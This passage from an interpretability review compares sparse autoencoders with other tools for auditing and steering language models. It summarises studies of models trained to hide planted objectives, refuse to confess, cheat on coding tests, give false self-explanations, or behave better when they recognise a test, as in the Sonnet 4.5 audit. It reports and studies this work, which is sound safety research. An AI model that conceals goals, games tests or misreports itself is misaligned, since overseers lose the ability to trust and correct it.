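| Digits | VAE | Unknown | 40% |
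| Digits | InfoGAN | Unknown | 51% |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | Unknown | 62% |
| Digits | β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | Unknown | 73% |

On the shapes and curves, people rebuilt more targets when the DCI score was higher, so the score tracks something readers can use. But the gaps in score were very wide, so we can't tell from this whether a code scoring 0.8 is easier to read than one scoring 0.7.

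Nobody knows the true factors of handwritten digits, so the digit models have no DCI score. InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE, two disentanglement methods that don't use labels, both did better than the plain autoencoder. But with 15 people per model and standard deviations of 23 to 31 percentage points, only the difference between the plain autoencoder and the model trained with labels is convincing. In the labelled model, one control chose the digit and the others changed its style.

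The true contrast is probably larger, because Ross and colleagues dropped participants who failed to rebuild a single digit. In the test of ten-number codes, they kept 42 per cent of the people who used the plain autoencoder and 88 per cent of those who used the model trained with labels. Among those kept, the completion rates were 35 and 71 per cent respectively.

A code could also do well in this test because it can produce fewer images, so people have fewer to search through. This can't be the whole explanation, because the true-factor code for the curves can reproduce every curve exactly and still did best. Ten students who talked through the digit task also gave a different explanation. When they understood the controls, they knew which one to move and in which direction. When they didn't, they moved one slider after another and watched the agreement figure, which one student said took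 so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it.

Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional quiz, in which people saw an image or a curve and guessed whether one hidden number was low, medium or high by comparing it with labelled examples. On the curves, people scored 81 per cent with the plain autoencoder and 65 per cent with the true factors, although the true factors should have scored higher. People were matching pictures without working out what the number meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge from examples, such as a wave's phase, where a value near zero looks the same as one near a full turn. People label SAE features from examples too, so being able to apply a label to examples doesn't prove that they understand the feature.

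Ross and colleagues suspect that limited working memory makes codes with 100 coordinates unreadable unless only a few coordinates matter at a time. An SAE's sparsity is meant to meet this condition, but a large SAE can still have a few hundred features active at each token, so an inspector needs some way to decide which to look at.

### When more separation made a code harder to read

Also in 2021, Liu, Thermos and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* that separating features beyond a "sweet spot" made models worse at their tasks and their codes harder to interpret. They studied models that split an image into content, a stack of maps showing where things are, and style, a short list of numbers for properties such as colour and texture. They added or removed design constraints one at a time, then measured the models' performance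 and the correlation between content and style, where a lower correlation means more separation.

In a model that locates body parts in fashion photographs, the original design had a correlation of 0.65 and scored 0.71. A variant with much better separation (a correlation of 0.25) scored only 0.58, and one with worse separation (0.76) scored 0.47. When only 1.5 per cent of the training scans had labels, the best variant of a model that outlines structures in heart scans was slightly less separated than the original. With all the labels available, every variant did about equally well.

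The evidence about readability is weaker. Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether different objects or body parts appeared in different maps, and counted the content as interpretable if they did. The more separated variants of the body-part model were no longer interpretable by this standard. But strict constraints on the content, such as forcing each point of the image into a single map, made it more readable. When the researchers removed these constraints, the objects spread across many maps.

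So the study doesn't show that separation in general reduces readability. A model can get better at separating content from style while getting worse at separating an arm from a leg within the content. A disentanglement score matters to a reader only if it measures separation between the things she wants to tell apart.

### Readable models and unnoticed mistakes

Someone can understand a model and still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each property of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers varied whether participants saw the weights as well as the predicted price, and whether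 the model used two properties or eight. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour must have come from how the researchers presented the model.

The model had an obvious flaw. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers put a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment at the end of the test.

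In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-property model were best at predicting the model's prices. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model's inflated price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

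The researchers think people had too much to look at when they could see the weights. In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

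These participants were laypeople doing a short paid task, and a professional auditor would look harder. Still, the participants had everything they needed on the screen, with correct names, in a model simple enough to work out by hand. An SAE has far more features, with less reliable names. If people miss a fault even in these conditions, a readable code probably needs something that directs attention to the relevant part, as the note did.

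### Auditing models with planted behaviours

The best-known auditing game is described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in its training reward, and then trained it not to reveal that objective when people tried to extract it. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it, which shows that auditors can uncover a goal that a model has learned to conceal. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the game.

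In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, built a version that anyone can repeat, with a language model as the auditor. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some copies always flatter the user, for example, and others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with chats that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the copies not to confess, with a milder and a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

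The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with a model and usually had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that makes the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
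| A helper that makes the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that forces the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 staged conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's responses, not its internals. In each, a second language model writes varied prompts, and the target model answers them in an unusual format. For example, a model that doesn't disclose its behaviour when responding as the assistant may reveal it when writing the user's side of the conversation.

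SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of target model, even though Sheshadri and colleagues had filtered the SAE's output heavily for the auditor. They ran each model on 50 general questions, took the 50 strongest features at each token, and had a language model discard the tokens where the features didn't share a theme.

There was one clear success. Some of the copies express scepticism about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. For the copies trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, the auditor's results were:

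| Tool | Runs in which the auditor found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 1 of 16 |
| SAE features | 8 of 16 |
| A model that describes activations in English | 14 of 16 |
| Helper that forces first words | 15 of 16 |
| Helper that continues raw texts | 15 of 16 |

The SAE showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the auditor to ask about AI policy until it noticed that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular. So the features helped the auditor find a question it hadn't thought of, as their defenders hope, but the other tools did this more reliably.

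In another case, the auditor didn't follow up on a useful clue from the features. Some copies cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats used in programming contests, but nothing marked it as important, and the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a more capable one might make better use of such clues.

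The results also depended on how the researchers trained the models. On copies trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with tools that look inside the model, against 40.2 per cent with chat alone. On copies with the stronger training, these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles a fault that arises naturally in a future model. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method to evaluate tools, notes that it is unclear whether benefits measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

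### When the model explains itself falsely

If a model would reveal a behaviour to anyone who asked in the right way, an internal tool may get credit for an answer that prompting alone could have produced. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, and they state it as a bound. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's answer Y to a new input X. She has a record D of earlier questions and answers, the model's own explanation V, and the output W of an internal tool. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the given information, then

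0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces her uncertainty about Y once she has D, V and X. If it is 0.02 nats, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. If it is zero, the tool can add nothing, however detailed its output looks. A fair comparison of tools therefore has to keep D and V the same and include cases in which V is missing or false.

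Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each with a hidden rule for answering yes or no. Each input lists ten named properties of something, such as a car for sale or a film, and the rule depends on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on properties the rule doesn't use. A language model then guessed each rule from ten inputs, the trained model's answers to them, and the output of one tool. A second language model applied the guess to 90 new inputs.

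| Information besides the ten answers | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (based on gradients) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

The margins of error are about two points, so the SAE tied with using no tool. Relevance patching is one of a family of methods that use gradients to measure how much the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if a property changed slightly. These methods helped even when the model gave a false account of itself.

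The researchers also tested whether each tool's output showed which properties were part of the rule. The gradient methods' output identified them with an AUROC above 0.79, but the SAE's output did no better than chance, about 0.5. The methods that read the model's state mostly showed which properties the text mentioned and what their values were. For example, a feature for a car's colour can be active whenever the text mentions the colour, whether or not the colour affects the decision. An inspector therefore can't tell from a list of active features which ones the model uses to make a decision.

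An AI agent then spent about 25 hours testing 78 variants to try to improve on these tools. It tried SAE features, among other things, and found no new kind of useful signal.

However, *Pando* doesn't test whether SAE features can reveal a concept that nobody had in mind, which would be their main strength. The text already names the ten properties, and the auditor knows from the start that the rule is about them. The auditor also can't choose its own questions. *Pando* is still good evidence that SAE features don't show which known inputs matter.

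### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic examined the model's internal states, in what it believes was the first such audit of a leading language model. No one had planted a fault in the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes a search for whatever had changed during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

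The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training, and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They ran an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts. Some prompts were staged scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research, and others were ordinary chat. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had grown between the early snapshot and the final model.

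On the staged scenarios, several features for fake or fictional material were among the ten that had grown most. In the blackmail scenarios, the feature that grew most was for machine-generated text, followed by one for AI safety and the rationalist community, an online movement that often discusses it. A feature for fake or suspicious content came fifth, and one for fictional content seventh. The model seemed to represent the scenarios as artificial more strongly than it had before. For one set of scenarios, the team measured the features only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the features couldn't merely reflect its own remarks about being tested.

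An inspector still had to pick these features out of the ranking. The same top-ten lists included features for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code, and on ordinary chat nearly all the top features were about conversation format. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people relabelled the features that looked important.

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its test results make it look safer than it is. So the team suppressed the internal directions related to this recognition while Sonnet 4.5 ran, and in some settings its behaviour got worse. In the most cited case, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. In most of the additional failures, the model went along with harmful requests or with the bad course of action a scenario suggested, and there was no sign of hidden goals. Even with the most damaging suppression,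 Sonnet 4.5 was no more misaligned than the earlier models Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Awareness of being tested therefore accounted for only part of its apparent improvement over those models.

This is the best example so far of internal analysis changing what developers concluded about a real model, but the SAE deserves only part of the credit. Anthropic had already noticed that the model was saying more and more often that it suspected a test. The team also used a method that has no features at all, called logit diff amplification. It takes the scores that the old and the new model give to each possible next token and exaggerates the difference:

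amplified score = new + α (new − old)

If the old model gives a token a score of 1 and the new model gives it 2, the amplified score with α = 1 is 3. On the staged scenarios, the amplified model called the situation a test more often than the real model did, and often earlier in its answer. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the real model may represent the scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to mention it. The SAE comparison suggested the same thing.

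The SAE comparison found no features for deception or secrecy, which Anthropic treats as mildly reassuring but far from conclusive. The comparison can only detect growth in features the SAE contains, and nobody knows whether the SAE would contain a feature for this model's secrecy, if the model had one.

Anthropic later used SAE features to monitor a model during post-training. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), an automated pipeline first identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, awareness of being tested and distress. It then sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training to flag cases for attention. Unlike in the Sonnet 4.5 comparison, the developers already knew which concepts they were worried about. When the concept is known, a probe is the obvious alternative, and probes did better in the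 tests on harmful requests.

### Asking for a description in English

An activation oracle found the bias against regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for the SAE. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert activations from the target model into reserved positions in the oracle's prompt, next to a question in ordinary English. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the activation's position in the text, or what the developer's instructions to the model contained. The oracle can also take as input the difference between two activations or the direction of an SAE feature, so it could in principle help label an SAE's features.

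Natural language autoencoders can describe an activation without being given a question about it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes them as two copies of the target model, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The overall design is the same as an SAE's, except that the activation is converted into a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this removes the later step of labelling. Most of the difficulties with feature labels discussed earlier, such as the "living room" feature that didn't respond to French, arise in that step.

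But the descriptions can be false. Natural language autoencoders make claims about the input text that are demonstrably wrong, and according to *From Correlation to Cause* the rate doesn't fall as training goes on. This is perhaps to be expected, since training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, and a false detail can do that if it brings the second copy closer to the right state. Activation oracles have problems of their own:

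- An oracle can fail to name a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports such blind spots for particular concepts after further training of the oracle.
- The confidence that an oracle states can be a poor guide to whether it is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that signs of uncertainty in the activations don't show up in the confidence that the model writes. One remedy is to ask several times and keep only the answers that agree.

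SAE labels are also often wrong, but they are easier to check than an oracle's statements, which read the same whether they are true or false. The strength of an SAE feature on a given text is the same each time it is computed, and anyone can look up the texts on which the feature is active and see whether the label fits.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor can do next. In *AuditBench* the auditor could chat with the model, so it could discard a wrong hint after a few questions and follow a right one to the answer. An occasional invented description is tolerable there. It would be much more serious in the case that worries Marks most, where a model behaves perfectly in every test, because the auditor would have no behaviour to check the description against.

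### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of SAEs now often say that discovery is their real advantage, since an SAE, unlike a probe, lists features without being told what to look for. The evidence partly supports this. In *Pando*, where the auditor knew all the candidate properties in advance, SAE features did not improve accuracy in predicting a model's decisions. They did help uncover the bias against regulation and contributed to the finding about Sonnet 4.5, and in both cases the investigators didn't know beforehand what they would find. The question-mark feature that exposed a flaw in DeepMind's data on harmful requests was also unexpected.

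For this purpose, however, separated features should be compared with other discovery methods rather than with probes. Natural language autoencoders also produce descriptions without being given a question, logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever has changed, and the prompting helpers in *AuditBench* bring out behaviours that the auditor hadn't guessed. In the one controlled comparison where SAE features clearly helped an auditor find a hidden behaviour, three of these other methods did better. Even an ordinary classifier can reveal something unexpected, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with their data sets.

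SAE features may still be better for comparing large collections of text or successive versions of a model. Researchers can measure the same feature on millions of tokens in each version and rank the changes, which is how the features for fake content reached the top of Anthropic's lists. Such a ranking also tells people where to look first, much as the note did for the apartment buyers. English descriptions are harder to count and compare, because the same activation can produce differently worded descriptions.

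No one has yet tested this advantage properly. Anthropic didn't report how long its team would have taken to notice the same change without an SAE, and in the auditing games the researchers planted the behaviours and so knew what there was to find. A better test would use faults that arose by accident and that developers later discovered by other means. Separate teams would get model snapshots from before the discovery, along with different tools. If the teams with SAEs found the faults sooner than teams with prompting helpers or English descriptions, that would be good evidence that separated features help people discover what a model has learned.

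## Do separated features make a model's behaviour easier to change?

If a feature represents only one thing, changing it should change that thing and little else. For example, someone who found a feature for flattery could turn it down, and the model should flatter less but otherwise behave much as before.

In the original code for colour and size, setting c to 2 and leaving s alone turns a small blue object red. In the rotated code, raising u by 2 makes the object both redder and larger, because u mixes the two properties. But if the direction for colour, (0.71, 0.71), is known, adding twice that direction gives (1.41, 1.41), the code for a small red object. Steering works along any direction, just as a linear classifier does, so a separated code allows no better edit than a mixed code whose directions are known. The separated code helps by supplying the directions, so nobody has to find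 them with labelled examples.

### Two ways an edit can go wrong

A feature's direction may affect more than its label suggests. With the three overlapping directions from the first section, if only feature 2 is on, at strength 1, the code is (−½, 0.87). Adding feature 1's direction, (1, 0), moves the code to (½, 0.87), so an edit meant only to add feature 1 also cuts the reading for feature 2 from 1 to ½. An SAE feature may also be a blend of several features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews research in which SAEs fully recovered the true monosemantic features only when those features were extremely sparse.

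Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured such side effects for 300 SAE features in each of four language models. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of many texts, then recorded how the next-token scores and the SAE features of a later layer changed. An edit counted as clean if it pushed the scores the same way in every text and moved few other features. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor of side effects was how crowded a feature's direction was by similar directions, which fits the arithmetic above, but other statistics predicted better in the other models. Picking features by their predicted cleanliness made edits both steadier and narrower in GPT-2 small, but in each of the other three models it clearly improved only steadiness or only narrowness. A developer can therefore screen features before editing, but has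 to work out the screening rule again for each model.

An edit can also fail because the same content is stored elsewhere. In early work at Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda looked at how an SAE for GPT-2 XL divided up the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly". At the word "weddings", two separate features for weddings were active, with strengths of 63 and 37, which researchers call feature splitting. Switching off only the stronger one would leave the other on.

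Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found signs that splitting weakens steering. The usual method compares texts with and without a wanted quality, scores each feature by how much it differs between them, and changes the top-scoring features. On Gemma 2 2B, they kept the 50 top-scoring features, drew 50 more at random from the next 100, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the random draws steered better than the top 100. They think the scores miss features that point in nearly the same direction as the top-scoring ones and have much the same effect. Including these neighbours raised the success rate at making Llama 2 7B's text less toxic from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent with one scoring rule, and by 1.3 to 2.2 points with three others. Most gains on Gemma 2 2B were about one point or less. Their sets ranged from 100 to 1,500 features,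 so even successful steering of this kind required changing many features to control one quality.

### AxBench

Conmy and Nanda also had one of the first successes with steering through SAE features. Earlier researchers had made GPT-2 XL write angrily by adding the difference between its activations for "Anger" and "Calm". The SAE feature that activated most strongly on the word "Anger" was clearly about anger, and adding that feature alone produced more angry text for the same damage to the model's general predictions. For steering towards weddings, a vector built from hand-picked interpretable features worked much worse than the original difference between the activations for two sentences. Some of the features left out came from the sentence that the method subtracts, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and Conmy and Nanda weren't sure why those features mattered.

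These demonstrations left out obvious comparisons, such as asking the model to write about weddings. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) included them. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-following versions of both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features, so each concept had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. Methods that learn from examples received 144 per concept, half of which contained the concept.

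For concept detection, each method had to tell passages that contain the concept from passages that don't, including near misses that use a related word in another sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed the concept into its answers. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

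score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero rating scores zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best using half of the instructions, and scored the methods on the other half.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Written instructions | 0.929 | 0.894 |
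| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (2B model only) | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
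| SAE with labelled examples | Uses the feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE-steered answers had an average steering score of 0.165. Any answer with no zeros on the three criteria scores at least 1, so at most about one in six included the concept, followed the instruction and made sense.

A method that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A direction can separate two sets of texts without having much effect on the rest of the network.

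Wu and colleagues blame part of the SAEs' poor result on the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. They also mention an earlier study in which SAEs did best at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) in code, though Smith and colleagues at DeepMind consider that case somewhat niche. Prompting belongs in the comparison even though it has an unusual advantage, that developers train these models to follow instructions, because a developer who wants a model to mention a concept can use that advantage. The ranking fits Marks's expectation that ordinary methods work best where people can easily provoke and recognise a behaviour, as they can with every concept in AxBench.

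### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that much of the SAEs' weakness came from changing the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". Turning it up had no useful effect until the model began repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up a feature for hair in a later layer gave fluent sentences about a girl's hair, although that feature's activity had no visible connection with the word "hair" in the input. Few features scored highly as both input and output features.

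One way to find output features is to turn a feature up on a neutral opening, "In my experience," and check whether the words its direction points to become more likely. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. On AxBench, with Gemma 2 9B, discarding features that failed this check raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one of two layers and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at those layers, and prompting about 1.07 at both.

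Filtering raised the scores of Arad and colleagues' SAEs to about 1.9 times their unfiltered level at one layer and 1.2 times at the other. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the lower scores Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs. The filter also discards concepts whose features steer badly, so the filtered scores probably cover an easier set of concepts than the baselines' scores.

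Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They matched each SAE feature to the tag whose posts it was most reliably active on, then kept only the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, though the features came close to it at getting the concept into the answer. But the method needs labelled data, and the main attraction of an SAE for steering is that it doesn't. Keeping only the best matches also limits the test to topics the SAE already represents well.

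Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They see its value in research, where changing a feature can confirm that its label describes a real effect and not a quirk of the texts used to label it. That is a sensible use, but *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* also reports that SAEs with parts frozen at random values edit models about as well as fully trained ones. A successful edit is therefore better evidence that the label is right than that training found the model's own features.

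The difference between input and output features makes it harder to inspect a model and then fix it with the same features. People usually label a feature from the texts on which it is active, but the features with the clearest labels are often not the ones that change what the model writes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes such a gap across several model sizes and SAE designs.

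### Taking gender out of a classifier

Removing a concept may suit separated features better than adding one, because a prompt can't easily tell a classifier what to ignore. SHIFT, the technique that Marks and his colleagues tried on biographies, does this. In that test, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses after training on male professors and female nurses only. The method has five steps:

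1. Run the biographies through a language model, average its activations over all the tokens of each one, and train a linear classifier on the averages.
2. Find the SAE features inside the language model that affect the classifier's output most.
3. Have a person look at each of these features and mark those that are irrelevant to the profession, such as features for female pronouns.
4. Switch off the marked features whenever the classifier runs.
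5. Optionally, train the classifier a little more on the same biographies with those features still off.

They then tested the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, so a classifier using gender alone would be right half the time. With Pythia-70M, a very small language model, accuracy was about 62 per cent before the features were turned off, about 88 per cent afterwards, and about 93 per cent after the further training. A classifier trained on balanced biographies also reached 93 per cent. The person never needed a labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor.

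*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests the simpler method of deleting the gendered words. A classifier trained on the shortened biographies was 92.7 per cent accurate on the unbiased set, while one trained on unbiased biographies scored 89 per cent. The first classifier scored higher on one random seed, which probably means little. The test used a different model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for SHIFT. It also used only the model's embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before the network has related the tokens to one another. Single words are evidently enough to identify both the profession and the gender. An SAE that had learned only features for individual words could therefore have passed the original test, and the post calls the task too simple to validate SHIFT.

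Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones, but he still sees the same reason to try it. He writes that interpretability may or may not be good at discovering that a classifier relies on gender, but once people know this, they can use interpretability to remove that reliance without labelled data that isolates gender. One reader of the post thought SHIFT's advantage was instead that it can expose a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know what to delete.

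Deleting words works for gender because a short list of English words carries most of it. A harder version of the test could use sarcasm, which has no such list. It would need to check whether an SAE has a few clean features for sarcasm, and whether they can be switched off without changing the rest of the text's meaning.

Some evidence suggests that switching off features can reduce one behaviour without harming a related ability. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller switched off selected SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. This reduced the model's stereotypes about race, gender and profession, and the model still recognised demographic groups from names as accurately as before. This is a stricter test than the biographies, because the model had to keep its knowledge of the groups and lose only the stereotypes.

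A critic suggested that SHIFT's ability to pick out gender comes from the general text that researchers use to interpret the SAE's features. That text does include women who are professors. Marks replied that he would expect to interpret the features about as well from the biased biographies alone. Even if the critic is right, SHIFT makes use of unlabelled text in a way that a classifier trained on the biographies can't.

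### Correcting or leaving out a concept

Marks knows of only one other technique that works without data isolating the unwanted concept, the concept bottleneck model. Suppose, to simplify, that such a model rates bone spurs and joint narrowing in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3 each and adds the ratings to get the severity of arthritis. If it wrongly rates the spurs 0 instead of 2, a doctor can correct the rating and the severity rises by 2. Koh and colleagues reported that accuracy improved significantly when people corrected mistaken concept ratings in this way.

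A developer can try to keep gender out of the decision about profession by leaving it off the list of concepts. Since the answer depends only on the listed concepts, gender can affect it only through them. For example, if the model rates "works in a hospital" slightly higher for every woman, the last step can learn to use the difference, and the concept then carries information about gender that its name doesn't mention.

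The same edit is less complete in a general language model. In Steerling-8B, someone can set a named concept to zero, but the unnamed concepts and the remainder may still hold some of its content.

### Removing a concept while a model trains

SHIFT removes a concept from a classifier. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), among them Marks, extended the idea to the fine-tuning of a language model, where the aim is to control what the model learns from data that nobody has changed. They look for directions in the activations, decide which ones stand for something unwanted, and remove those directions at every step of training. For a direction d of length 1, removal replaces an activation h by

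h′ = h − (h · d) d

In the rotated code for colour and size, the large red object is (2.83, 0) and the direction for colour is (0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 2, so removal subtracts (1.41, 1.41) and leaves (1.41, −1.41), the code for the large blue object. Removal makes colour 0 for every object, so training can't teach the model to rely on it. After training, the model runs without the removal.

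They first tried this on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the training data. A later experiment used insecure code. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When the unwanted directions were removed during training, the models still learned to write insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained in the usual way.

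The directions for this method can come from an SAE or from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the directions along which activations vary most and does not optimise for sparsity. The method needs directions that a person can interpret, so its success is evidence for the value of interpretable directions in general more than for SAEs in particular. A developer could often get a similar result by adding examples of good behaviour to the training data, but the experiment deliberately excludes that option.

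### How often the isolating data are missing

The case for editing with separated features is therefore strongest in a narrow set of situations, where someone wants to change how a model uses a concept but has no labelled data that isolate it. Marks thinks such situations account for most of the value of interpretability, and he attributes only about 35 per cent of the expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated.

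The commenter who doubted that such situations would come up often is probably right about concepts that people can name and write about. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the examples for AxBench at less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than one cent. Biographies of male nurses and female professors would cost about as little. Someone who has them can train the classifier on balanced data, or compute a direction for gender from the difference in means, without an SAE.

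Writing more training examples doesn't help when nobody can label them, such as when people can't tell whether a model is giving the true answer or the one its judge would believe. Editing features is most needed in these cases, but features for truth and for expert opinion may be just as hard to tell apart, so an inspector might pick the wrong one.

Separated features look more promising for changing a model that recognises tests. Testers may have no examples of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, but they can try to suppress its internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, this needs only a direction for "this is a test", which testers may be able to find without an SAE by comparing staged scenarios with ordinary conversations.

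## Does inspection need the features to be the model's own?

An inspector who sees that a feature for fake content was active takes this as a fact about the model. It could instead be a fact about the SAE, which has to describe every activation with some set of features, whether or not the model has any of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues used prediction tasks to look for evidence that SAE features match something real. People who value readable features without better accuracy give up this evidence, so they need another way to tell whether the SAE found a feature in the model or invented it. Saliency maps looked just as convincing for untrained networks, so readability alone is not enough.

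### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Disentanglement researchers have a proof that bears on this problem. Suppose that the true factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d at least 2, vary independently, so that their joint density is a product:

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

Locatello and colleagues proved that there are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f that scramble the factors in the following way:

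- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u. A small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z), so the code f(z) is completely entangled.
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u. The scrambled code has exactly the same distribution as the true factors, so its coordinates are just as independent.

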